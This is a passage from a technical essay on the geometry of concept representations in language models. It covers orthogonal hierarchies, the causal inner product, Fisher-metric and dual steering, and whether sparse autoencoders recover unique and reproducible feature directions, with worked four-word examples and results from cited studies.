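*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers a simpler explanation of the orthogonal hierarchies. Words that are close in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text, and this tendency falls roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart built artificial word vectors from this rule alone and applied Park and colleagues' test to them. The steps from parent to child were again nearly orthogonal to the parent, though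 not exactly orthogonal even without noise. A model could therefore acquire the pattern just by learning which words occur together.

Besides right angles, their theory predicts that in a symmetrical hierarchy, the directions with the most variance should separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and those with less variance should separate finer ones, such as birds and fish. They tested this on up to 5,000 small hierarchies of 15 words for each of 21 starting words. Gemma-2B's unembeddings matched the prediction much better than shuffled vectors did, whether the shuffling was across the whole vocabulary or only within each hierarchy. The match held with and without whitening, though it was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. This is good evidence that the trained vectors contain hierarchical structure and that whitening did not create it.

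### Languages and atoms

In their study of European languages, Marinov and colleagues avoided part of the problem by focusing on the exceptions to orthogonality, but random vectors could produce some of these exceptions too. Related languages often share spellings, and words spelled the same way usually have the same token and therefore the same vector. For example, "mesa" means "table" in both Spanish and Portuguese, while the Italian word is "tavolo" and the French is "table". The directions French⇒Spanish and Italian⇒Portuguese may therefore share the vector for "mesa" even though they have no language in common. Shuffling the vectors among tokens would keep these shared tokens in place, so it would show how much of the overlap they cause.

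They also found that the four Germanic languages in the study form a tetrahedron roughly orthogonal to the direction for the whole family, but four random points would also form a tetrahedron. If the family's word list simply combines the lists for its languages, the arithmetic of the six-token example explains the orthogonality. The finding that closely related languages are closer together is more informative, though shared tokens could contribute to that too.

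In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) define an "atomic inner product" from the statistics of a network's internal vectors rather than its unembeddings. They use it to compare "atoms", directions that combine to rebuild those vectors. If each internal vector uses at most K atoms, they prove that different combinations remain distinguishable as long as every pair of atoms has a cosine below 1/(2K − 1) in absolute value. For K = 50 the limit is 0.0101, so every angle must be within 0.6 degrees of 90. Near-orthogonality is a condition for telling atoms apart here, not a claim about which concepts are separable.

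The "stability" score from Hu and colleagues measures how far a set of atoms meets this condition. If the score is roughly the share of pairs below the limit, random directions with K = 50 atoms per vector would score about 37% in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and about 45% in Gemma 2 9B, which has 3,584. Hu and colleagues report 39% and 49% on Wikipedia text for a standard method of finding atoms that also uses 50 per vector. Their own method scores above 98%, but random directions could also reach 98% if each vector used only about ten atoms.

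A high stability score is therefore weak evidence that the atoms are meaningful. The method's accuracy in rebuilding the internal vectors is better evidence, because a few random directions could not rebuild them as well. Its atoms accounted for 97% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's internal vectors. Hu and colleagues also found that more stable atoms tended to have clearer meanings.

### A control that would separate discovery from construction

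The best control is to shuffle the unembeddings among the tokens and repeat the whole analysis. The covariance doesn't depend on which token has which vector, so the shuffled model has exactly the same M as the real one. The dimension and word lists are also unchanged. Any result that still appears after shuffling comes from M, the dimension or the word lists, so only the difference between the real and shuffled results can reflect what the words mean.

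Two precautions would make the comparison more informative. Researchers should estimate each concept from words not used for any other concept in the comparison, so that shared words cannot create overlaps. They should also decide in advance which pairs of concepts are separable, then test whether the inseparable pairs have larger cosines than the separable ones. Cosines near zero for the separable pairs are not enough evidence of structure, because the shuffled model will have them too.

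This control can show that the trained vectors contain structure, but not that the causal inner product is the right way to measure it. Checking that would mean repeating the test with other choices of M, such as the identity matrix, a covariance that gives common words more weight, and a covariance from a random half of the vocabulary. If they all separated the two groups of pairs equally well, the test would give no reason to prefer the causal inner product. If the angle between two concepts changed a lot from one half of the vocabulary to the other, it would depend more on the choice of tokens than on how the model relates the concepts.

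## Can the model's own outputs supply the metric?

The causal inner product weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so adding or removing tokens can change the angles between concepts. Another proposal measures a change in an internal vector by how much it changes the model's output probabilities. Two internal states are then close if they lead to nearly the same predictions, whatever coordinates describe them. The resulting inner product is the Fisher metric, a standard tool of information geometry, the study of distances between probability distributions.

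### From probabilities to an inner product

Let ψ(λ) be the logarithm of the total in the softmax formula, log Σ exp(λᵀγ(y)). The log-probability of token y is then λᵀγ(y) − ψ(λ). Suppose we add a displacement δ to the context vector λ. The KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one is the average of log(old probability / new probability), with each token weighted by its old probability. It works out as

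KL = ψ(λ + δ) − ψ(λ) − δᵀE[γ | λ]

where E[γ | λ] is the average unembedding vector under the current prediction. This average is also the gradient of ψ, so the KL divergence is the error of a straight-line approximation to ψ. For small δ the second derivatives of ψ determine that error, and they form the covariance matrix of the unembeddings under the current prediction:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ, with H = Cov[γ | λ]

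H is symmetric and never gives a negative length, so it defines an inner product on displacements if only the zero displacement has length zero. H changes with λ, so it is a metric rather than a single inner product. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) independently derives the same matrix.

In the four-word example with all words equally likely, H has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). The table compares the approximation with the exact KL divergence. Within each pair of rows, both displacements raise the gender log-odds by the same amount.

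| Displacement | Change in gender log-odds | ½δᵀHδ | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.0250 | 0.0249 |
| (0.2, −0.2) | 0.4 | 0.0200 | 0.0199 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2.50 | 1.76 |
| (2, −2) | 4 | 2.00 | 1.33 |

The displacement that leaves the language unchanged produces a smaller KL divergence at both step sizes, but the approximation is accurate only for the small steps. It also works well for small steps in real models. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested it on 99 combinations of model, layer depth and prompt, across 11 models. The ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

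### Earlier layers and the steering rule

Researchers usually steer a model at an intermediate layer. Let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of the final vector λ with respect to the state h at that layer. A small displacement δ of h moves λ by about Jδ, so its cost is

½ (Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) = ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

G is the pullback of H to the earlier layer. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometric Wall* that two states can be close in ordinary distance but far apart under the pullback metric, or vice versa.

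To steer, we want the displacement that changes a probe's reading qᵀδ by a given amount at the lowest cost. A Lagrange multiplier gives Gδ = νq for some number ν, so

δ ∝ G⁻¹q

This is the conversion formula from the first section with M = G.

Now describe the intermediate state in new coordinates, h′ = Bh, and let the later layers compensate. J becomes JB⁻¹, so G becomes B⁻ᵀGB⁻¹. The probe has to give the same readings as before, so q becomes B⁻ᵀq. The new steering vector is

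(B⁻ᵀGB⁻¹)⁻¹B⁻ᵀq = BG⁻¹q

which is the old steering vector in the new coordinates. The two versions therefore have the same effect on the model. At the last layer, H also ignores any fixed vector β added to every unembedding, because a covariance does not depend on the origin. This does not contradict the proof by Yao and colleagues that no rule can convert probes into displacements consistently. Their result covers rules that see only the probe, whereas this rule also uses G, which changes along with the coordinates.

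### Chentsov's theorem

The usual argument for the Fisher metric is a theorem by the statistician Nikolai Chentsov about distances between probability distributions. Invariance under coordinate changes is not enough to single out the Fisher metric, because the inner product obtained by whitening with the covariance of the unembeddings is also invariant.

If a distribution gives each outcome a the probability p_a, and a small change moves those probabilities by u_a, the Fisher metric assigns the change the squared length

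Σ u_a² / p_a

Suppose that whenever the outcome is "queen", someone flips a coin and writes the word in red or blue ink. The coin carries no information about the model, so it is reasonable to require that it leave distances between predictions unchanged. It splits p into two halves and u into two halves, and the Fisher contribution is

(u/2)²/(p/2) + (u/2)²/(p/2) = u²/p

as before. The ordinary squared distance, Σ u_a², fails this requirement, because the contribution of "queen" drops from u² to u²/2.

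Chentsov proved that the Fisher metric is the only one, up to scale, that stays the same under every such split and every relabelling of outcomes. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) presents the theorem in terms of these splits. The proof reduces every case to uniform distributions. At a uniform distribution all outcomes are interchangeable, which leaves only one possible metric up to scale. A distribution such as (1/3, 2/3) becomes uniform if we split the second outcome into two equally likely ones, so invariance under splitting fixes the metric there too. The same argument works whenever the probabilities are fractions, and continuity extends the result to all other distributions.

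The theorem depends heavily on its condition. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) obtains uniqueness up to a constant by requiring only that the metric be monotone under sufficient statistics (summaries that lose no information about which distribution produced the data). But *Invariant metric under deformed Markov embeddings with overlapped supports* (2019) replaced the splits with a different kind of map between distributions and found that the invariant family was no longer unique. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) argues that some versions of the condition are too strong for exponential families, which include softmax distributions, and that a narrower set of transformations would be more natural.

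The condition also treats tokens as labels without meaning. If "Queen" and "toaster" are equally likely, moving a little probability from "queen" to "Queen" counts as the same distance as moving it to "toaster". One could reasonably want the first change to count as smaller. Picozzi notes that describing movement between separate sets of tokens also requires a distance between the tokens themselves, which the Fisher metric does not provide.

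### Whitening as a special case

When all tokens are equally likely, H is the covariance of the unembeddings over the vocabulary, Cov(γ), and H⁻¹W is the steering vector that the causal inner product gives. For the four words, this vector points in the direction (1, −1). The causal inner product is therefore the Fisher geometry of a context with a uniform next-token distribution, which practically never occurs with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

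Weighting tokens by probability removes one arbitrary feature of whitening. Under the causal inner product, adding a second copy of "queen" changed the angle between gender and language. If the two copies have the same vector and split the original token's probability, H does not change.

H does change with the context, and the four words show when this affects the steering direction. In the plain version of the example, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" always equal those of "reine" against "roi". Gender and language are then statistically independent in every context, and

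H = aWWᵀ + bZZᵀ

where a is P(female) × P(male) and b is P(French) × P(English). This has the same form as the family of causal inner products described earlier, with the free parameters a and b now set by the current prediction. The steering direction for gender therefore stays at (1, −1) in every context.

The direction H⁻¹W can change if gender and language are correlated in the prediction. Some models add a fixed number, a bias, to each token's logit. If "king" and "reine" have a bias of 1.39, the logarithm of 4, a context vector of (0, 0) gives "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" the probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. H now has rows (1.85, 0.55) and (0.55, 0.25), and H⁻¹W points along (1, −2.2). This new direction raises the log-odds of female and lowers those of French. It has to lower the log-odds of French because most of the probability on female words is on "reine", so making female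 words more likely would otherwise make French more likely too.

The same model has different steering directions in other contexts. If the context multiplies the odds of both female and French by 100, the direction becomes about (1, −1.07). The direction can also vary with context in a model without biases. If we remove the biases and add the neutral fifth word from the earlier section, the direction is (1, −1) when all five words are equally likely and (1, −1.23) for the context vector (1, 1).

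Angles between concepts also depend on the context. With H⁻¹ as the inner product on unembedding differences, the cosine between gender and language is minus their correlation under the current prediction, so it is −0.6 at the probabilities above. To get one angle for the whole model, we would have to average over contexts and choose how to weight them.

### Dual steering

Park and colleagues developed this approach at the last layer in their February 2026 paper. They describe each prediction by both λ and a second vector, the average unembedding φ(λ) = E[γ | λ]. Ordinary steering adds the probe q to λ, whereas their method, dual steering, adds q to φ and then finds the context vector that produces the new φ. This avoids the type mismatch described in the first section, because φ and a probe both transform like unembedding vectors, apart from the shift β.

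Their theorem concerns all context vectors with a given probe reading, qᵀλ = c. Among these, the one whose prediction has the smallest KL divergence from the original satisfies

φ(new λ) = φ(old λ) + tq

for some number t. The reason is that the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the new λ is φ(new λ) − φ(old λ). At the minimum, moving along the set of allowed vectors cannot reduce the divergence, so this gradient must be parallel to q.

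The second half of the theorem is about side effects and needs a further condition. Take the context "He is my" and divide the possible next words into pairs such as "father" and "mother", and neutral words such as "friend". A prediction is concept-factorisable if the probability of each paired word is the probability of its gender times the probability of its pair. Equivalently, as *FishBack* shows, the odds of the second word against the first must be the same in every pair. The total KL divergence then splits into two parts:

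KL = P(paired words) × KL(gender) + KL(everything else)

where P(paired words) is their total probability before steering. If the probe reading fully determines the probability of female, the first part is the same for every allowed vector. Minimising the total therefore also minimises the change in everything else.

The biased four-word model doesn't satisfy the condition, since the odds of "queen" against "king" are 1 to 4 and those of "reine" against "roi" are 4 to 1. Dual steering still works in this model because the average unembedding is φ = P(female)W + P(French)Z, so adding a multiple of W to it changes the probability of female without changing the probability of French. The table compares four ways of raising the gender log-odds within each pair by 2.

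| Added to the context vector | Chosen by | any female word | any French word |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | | 50% | 50% |
| (1, 0) | the probe itself | 93% | 88% |
| (1, −1) | causal inner product of the four words | 88% | 73% |
| (1, −2.2) | one step along H⁻¹W | 79% | 45% |
| (1, −1.99) | dual steering | 81% | 50% |

Steering with the causal inner product raises the total probability of French, as in the earlier example with a neutral word. One long step along H⁻¹W overcorrects and lowers it, because H changes along the way. Dual steering accounts for this change, in practice by taking many small steps and recalculating H at each one.

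Park and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3-4B with three verb concepts (third person, "-ing" and past tense) and on English⇒French. They used contexts from ordinary web text where the model's three most likely next tokens all belonged to the pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. They also tested MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. The caption provides λ, and each image in a collection takes the place of a token.

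Dual steering preserved the rest of the prediction better than ordinary steering on three measures: the total probability of paired words, the KL divergence of everything else, and changes in ranking. Ordinary steering of MetaCLIP-2's caption "a photo of one cat" from cat towards dog made a picture of a cat and a dog together the most likely image along the way. Dual steering instead moved the probability from cat pictures to the matching dog pictures.

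Ordinary steering sometimes did well too, often when its direction was the difference between the average context vectors for the two sides of a concept. That difference is already a displacement, so it needs no conversion. Dual steering still kept the ranking of other words more stable.

### Testing the pullback metric

In May 2026, *FishBack* applied the rule δ ∝ G⁻¹q at intermediate layers of three language models. It used the same three verb concepts and steered each context until the new verb form's share of the two forms' combined probability reached 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. It measured side effects by the KL divergence among all tokens outside the verb pairs. For each alternative method, the table gives the median ratio of its divergence to *FishBack*'s at the same target.

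| | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 3, 6, 9, 11 | 8, 16 | 6, 18 |
| Five existing steering methods | 1.42 to 6.52 | 2.20 to 3.50 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| Best existing method in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| Same procedure with the identity instead of G | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row is the most informative because only the metric differs. Replacing G with the identity increased side effects by a median factor of 1.30 to 2.45. In Llama-3-8B, though, the Euclidean version did better in about 30% of cases, and at the deepest layers tested in the two larger models (24 and 27), the difference was no longer significant. The Qwen3-8B figure covers only cases where both versions reached the target, and the Euclidean version reached only 23% to 36% of targets in that model.

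The metric was very uneven at every layer. The effective number of directions that matter to the output was between 2% and 17% of the dimension in GPT-2 Small, and below 0.2% in the larger models. In GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B, using H at an intermediate layer without pulling it back through the Jacobian caused 1.35 to 3.56 times the side effects of using G.

These experiments show that the theory gives useful steering vectors. They are weaker evidence that Fisher distances describe how concepts are related, because the method minimises KL divergence and the test scores it by a KL divergence. By definition, no other metric could do better than G on total KL divergence to second order. The experiments also show that the advantage holds for large steps and for the tokens outside the concept.

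In September 2026, Picozzi found larger advantages for Fisher steps. Across 11 models, the side effects of Euclidean steps were on average 11.8 times those of Fisher steps a quarter of the way through the network, and 6.6 times at three quarters. Part of the gap with *FishBack* probably comes from differences in set-up. Picozzi compared small changes in log-odds, where the second-order theory is most accurate, while *FishBack* pushed the concept's probability as high as 0.9 and forced a fixed share of every step to lie along the probe.

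### Do different models share the geometry?

Picozzi also used the Fisher metric to compare models. Adding up Fisher lengths along the shortest path between two distributions p and q gives the distance

2 arccos Σ √(p_a q_a)

For each of ten models, Picozzi calculated this distance between the next-token predictions for every pair among 200 sentence openings. The models had 70 million to 7 billion parameters and included transformers and two other architectures. The rank correlation between two models' lists of distances averaged 0.88. It averaged 0.62 when the lists instead contained cosine distances between middle-layer states.

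The higher figure is robust to reparameterisation, which cannot change distances between outputs, but it gives little information about feature directions. Two models that both predict English well must give similar probabilities in similar contexts, so their output distances have to agree to some extent. Picozzi makes the same point and proves that accurate prediction forces this kind of convergence. The calculation behind the higher figure doesn't involve the internal vectors, so it doesn't measure whether the angles between them agree.

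### Which outputs, and over what horizon?

Chentsov's theorem gives one metric for each set of outcomes, but we have to choose the set. If we count only whether the next word is French, steering gender by (1, −1) in the plain four-word model counts as no change, because the probability of French stays the same. For MetaCLIP-2, the outcomes are the images the researchers collected, and a different collection would give a different H. Park and colleagues used two images for each description in their main experiments to keep the set balanced.

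Someone who wants a single steering vector for many prompts also has to decide which prompts' predictions to protect. Picozzi learned such vectors from four prompts and compared two versions of the metric, one averaged over those four and one averaged over four other "reference" prompts. The reference version changed the model's continuations of the reference prompts at most half as much as the other version did, and about a third to a sixth as much as Euclidean steering. The vectors still worked on eight new prompts. The choice of protected prompts therefore had a substantial effect even with the same model and goal.

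The metric also depends on how far ahead we measure effects. H and G measure the effect on the next token only. After "Once upon a", a model is almost certain that the next word is "time", so H is close to zero and nearly every displacement of the final vector has almost no length. At an intermediate layer, G is close to zero for the same reason. But later positions can attend to this intermediate state, so a displacement that barely affects the prediction of "time" could change the rest of the story. We could instead define the metric on the probabilities of whole continuations, where Chentsov's theorem would apply equally well. In the experiment with reference prompts, Picozzi measured side effects over whole continuations but calculated the metric from the next-token prediction at the end of each prompt.

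### Choices in the steering rule

KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the old and new predictions gives the same H for very small steps, so the metric is unaffected, but the results of larger steps differ. If we again raise the gender log-odds by 2 in the biased four-word model, minimising the divergence from the old prediction to the new one keeps French at 50%, as in the table. Minimising it in the opposite direction raises French to 59%.

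The methods also take the probe as given. The second half of the dual steering theorem assumes that the probe reading determines the concept's probability in every context. Park and colleagues found that this assumption did not strictly hold for their probes. For the same probe reading, the concept usually had a lower probability on the dual steering paths than in real contexts.

One of the two probes is the difference between average context vectors, which brings back the type mismatch in reverse, so H⁻¹q is no longer consistent under changes of coordinates. The other probe, the difference between average values of φ, transforms correctly. Dual steering did better than ordinary steering with both probes.

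The last choice brings back the inner product that the Fisher metric was supposed to replace. H⁻¹ exists only if H has full rank, and with very concentrated predictions it has almost none in practice. If a model gives nearly all its probability to "father" and "uncle", H measures the difference between those two words and hardly anything about gender. Both steering methods therefore add a multiple of the identity matrix and use

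δ ∝ (G + αI)⁻¹q

with H in place of G at the last layer. Where G is much larger than α, this hardly matters. Where G is much smaller, the rule behaves like ordinary Euclidean steering. *FishBack* sets α to the median of G's positive eigenvalues, so for half of the corresponding directions the Euclidean term accounts for at least half of the cost.

The added term also breaks the consistency under coordinate changes, except for rotations and reflections. For example, in the plain four-word model, in a context where French has a probability of 0.1%, the exact rule gives the direction (1, −1) for gender. With α = 0.005, the value that Park and colleagues used, the modified rule gives (1, −0.17), which is close to the probe itself. Multiplying the second coordinate of every word vector by 10 and dividing the context vector's second coordinate by 10 leaves the model's predictions unchanged. But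 with the same α, the modified rule then gives a direction that corresponds to (1, −0.95) in the original coordinates.

Picozzi measured this effect in Pythia-410M. Changing the coordinates and then adding a new identity matrix altered the steering vector by a median of 123% of its length. Transforming the original identity matrix along with everything else reproduced the original vector almost perfectly. This makes the procedure consistent, but someone still has to choose the coordinates in which the matrix starts as the identity, which Picozzi describes as a modelling choice.

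## Can sparsity pick out the feature directions?

The proposals so far choose an inner product and then compare directions under it. One can instead find the feature directions first and use them to define the inner product. As in the derivation of the causal inner product, any d linearly independent directions determine an inner product that makes them orthonormal. The axes that Adam favours are one candidate, though there is little evidence that they carry meaning. A more popular approach assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few of a network's many features are active on any one input.

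### The rotation that whitening leaves open

Suppose a matrix S whitens a set of vectors with covariance Σ, so that SΣSᵀ = I. For any rotation Q, the matrix QS whitens them too, because QSΣSᵀQᵀ = QQᵀ = I. Whitening therefore determines the angles between the vectors but not the choice of axes.

The four whitened words lie at (±1, ±1) relative to the centre of their square, with gender on the first axis and language on the second. Rotating them by 45 degrees keeps them white but moves them to (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41).

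Independent component analysis looks for axes on which the coordinates are statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. This condition selects the first pair of axes, gender and language, because a word's gender gives no information about its language. The coordinates on the second pair are dependent, since a word whose first coordinate is 1.41 must have 0 as its second.

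In *Independent component analysis, a new concept?*, Comon (1994) proved that if the data are h = Ds, where D is invertible and the entries of s are independent with at most one Gaussian, then the data determine D up to the order, sign and scale of its columns. The limit on Gaussian entries is necessary because a cloud of independent Gaussian variables with equal variance looks the same after any rotation.

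Language models probably violate the other conditions. An invertible D has only d columns, and features in text are rarely independent. Even the second copy of "roi" from earlier sections makes gender and language dependent.

### Uniqueness from sparsity

Sparse coding drops independence and allows more features than dimensions. It assumes that h = Dz, where D (the dictionary) has m columns and the code z has at most K nonzero entries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved a uniqueness theorem for non-negative codes. Its two main conditions are:

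- any 2K columns of D are linearly independent, by a fixed margin, so two different codes can't produce the same vector;
- every set of K features occurs together, in enough different proportions that the codes don't all fall into finitely many smaller subspaces.

Earlier theorems had shown that, apart from reordering, no other dictionary of the same size fits the data exactly with the same number of active features, K. Peng and colleagues added that no dictionary of any size can fit the data exactly with fewer than K active features, and that a smaller dictionary needs at least 2K for some inputs.

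An exact fit of this kind doesn't depend on an inner product. If an invertible matrix A changes h to Ah, the dictionary D becomes AD and the codes stay the same. In the ideal case, sparsity therefore gives the same directions, expressed in the new coordinates, under every such change.

The second condition is demanding, though. With 100,000 features and K = 32, there are about 10¹²⁴ sets of features that would have to occur. Some sets cannot occur at all, since a text about poodles is also about dogs. Let p be the direction of a parent feature such as "dog" and c that of a child feature such as "poodle". Whenever the child is active the parent is too, and for any λ ≥ 0

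z_p p + z_c c = (z_p + λz_c) p + z_c (c − λp)

The right-hand side uses the same number of features, active on the same inputs, but the child's direction is different. Sparsity can therefore identify when the two features are active without determining the angle between them. The debate over orthogonal hierarchies is about this kind of angle.

### The loss of a sparse autoencoder

In practice, researchers search for D with a sparse autoencoder. An encoder computes a code z from the internal vector h, usually with many more entries than h has, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as ĥ = Dz + b. In the original design, training minimises

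‖h − ĥ‖² + β Σ |z_j|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, and β sets its strength. The newer TopK design drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of the code.

Without the sparsity penalty, we could replace D by DB and z by B⁻¹z for any invertible B and get the same reconstruction. Yao and colleagues point out that the penalty generally rules out every B except those that reorder the coordinates of z or flip their signs. It therefore fixes the axes of the code space.

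The reconstruction error, by contrast, concerns the space of internal vectors, and there it uses the ordinary inner product. If h becomes Ah, the encoder and decoder can compensate so that every code stays the same, but an error e now costs eᵀAᵀAe instead of eᵀe. The cost of every error stays the same only if A is a rotation or a reflection. (In the residual stream, RMSNorm permits little else, so the Euclidean loss is at least consistent there.)

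The ordinary inner product also affects the penalty. Doubling a column of D and halving its code leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that feature's penalty, so researchers usually fix each column's Euclidean length at one.

For example, with the origin at "king" and negative codes allowed, two different dictionaries can rebuild all four words exactly. One contains gender (W) and language (Z). The other contains language and the diagonal W + Z, which leads from "king" to "reine". The table gives each dictionary's total penalty in three networks with identical outputs.

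| Coordinates | Length of W | Length of Z | Length of W + Z | Penalty with W and Z | Penalty with Z and W + Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 6.83 | 9.15 |
| Whitened | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 8.00 | 9.66 |
| A with rows (1, −2) and (0, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 6.83 | 5.66 |

In the third network, the penalty is lower for the dictionary without a gender feature. Counting active features does not distinguish the two dictionaries, because both use four in total.

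A different problem arises when the dictionary has room for three features, because adding a feature for "French woman" to those for "French" and "woman" can lower the penalty. Rebuilding "reine" from W and Z adds the length of W plus the length of Z to the penalty, whereas a separate feature for W + Z adds only the length of W + Z. By the triangle inequality, the second amount is never larger than the first, whichever inner product is used.

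### Changing the norm

In whitened coordinates, an error e in the internal vectors has squared length eᵀΣ⁻¹e. Directions in which the vectors vary little then count as much as those in which they vary a lot.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, applied only part of this step. They encoded and decoded in whitened coordinates but transformed the output back before calculating the error, so the reconstruction term stayed Euclidean. They trained autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and tested them on SAEBench, a set of interpretability tests. For autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept rose from 0.757 to 0.812. A score for removing spurious correlations rose from 0.176 to 0.271, while explained variance fell from 0.813 to 0.772. TopK autoencoders gained as much on the first test,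 but the change on the second was not significant.

Those results show that preprocessing matters, but they don't isolate the effect of the norm. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that effect more clearly. In the middle layers of ten language models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, mostly because of the outlier coordinates discussed earlier. Squared error then depends almost entirely on how well the autoencoder reconstructs that direction. The paper's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

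Training on whitened vectors in the same model reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39% but multiplied total Euclidean error by 2.4. Yet when Delisle and Tan inserted the reconstructions into the model, its prediction loss was lower with whitening (2.465) than without (2.505). Euclidean error evidently doesn't reliably predict the model's loss. In GPT-2, however, whitening made the prediction loss slightly worse.

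A more direct option is to measure error by its effect on the outputs, for example with the Fisher metric. Zaher and colleagues describe the mismatch between this metric and the usual loss but do not test it. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders to minimise the KL divergence between the model's original outputs and its outputs with the reconstruction inserted. These autoencoders preserved more of the model's performance than ordinary ones, with fewer active features and no loss of interpretability. However, an output loss places little constraint on directions that barely affect the outputs.

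### Do different runs find the same features?

If sparsity picks out unique directions, autoencoders that start from different random weights should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by pairing the features of two runs. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B, and 42% in a 32,768-feature dictionary for Pythia-160M. In Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of eight other runs. Larger dictionaries and more features active at once reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

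*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses 96 runs on GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears. In the paper, a feature counts as stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. The table compares several designs, including JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each feature.

| Design | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
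|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |

In the same experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, a much smaller share of the features was stable. The stable features therefore depend on what the model has learned, not just on the method.

The unstable features did not recur individually, but together they spanned much the same subspace in every run, so they were not pure noise either. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but each learned feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. We would expect this from the uniqueness theorem, because any three directions in a plane are linearly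 dependent. In such a subspace, sparsity leaves open much the same choice of axes as whitening does.

The two newer studies have compatible results, although they seem to disagree about which features are unstable, because they examined different groups of features. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of features and found that removing unstable ones had little effect on reconstruction or prediction. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions, then looked at the top 50. In five models, only 5% to 11% of these recurred in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary. Across all features, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation.

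The top-ranked features were unstable because TopK does not penalize large codes. A single feature can reconstruct the dominant direction, but so can two features 60 degrees from it on opposite sides, because their sideways components cancel. The pair needs twice the total activation, so an L1 penalty rules it out. Adding this penalty to TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 raised the share of recurring top-50 features from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

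But reproducibility alone doesn't show that features are real. Principal component analysis gives the same axes on every run on the same data, but few researchers regard those axes as a model's features.

### Do larger dictionaries keep the features of smaller ones?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features. Larger dictionaries contained features that smaller ones missed, but many of their other features were combinations of simpler ones. A second autoencoder, trained on the first one's decoder directions, could split these combinations up. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The Einstein feature resembles the "French woman" feature, which reduces activation without adding a new concept.

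Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They proved that a dictionary too small to hold every feature still recovers the most common ones, if the number of active features is right and no two features always occur together. They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into single vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. A match again required a cosine of 0.7, but comparing when features activate, which needs no inner product, gave 60% and 66% for the two models. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15%.

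They also predicted that broad features lost in medium-sized dictionaries would return in larger ones. A feature for words beginning with "a" roughly followed this pattern. It split into features for "ab", "ap" and so on at medium sizes, and the general feature returned alongside them at the largest size. But the pattern disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest, so the splitting depended on how many active features the researchers allowed.

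### Using pairs of texts, or the next layer

Sparsity may be easier to justify for differences between texts than for single texts, because two texts usually differ in fewer concepts than either contains. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train on the difference between the internal vectors of two texts. They assume that:

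- the vectors depend linearly on the concepts;
- the concepts that vary within pairs have linearly independent directions, so there are at most d of them;
- the differences span all the varying concepts;
- for any two varying concepts, some pairs change one without the other, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

Under the first three assumptions, perfect reconstruction identifies the changes in concepts up to an invertible linear map. A model's outputs leave the same ambiguity. If the fourth assumption also holds, and the limit on the number of active concepts equals the true average, the changes are identified up to order and scale.

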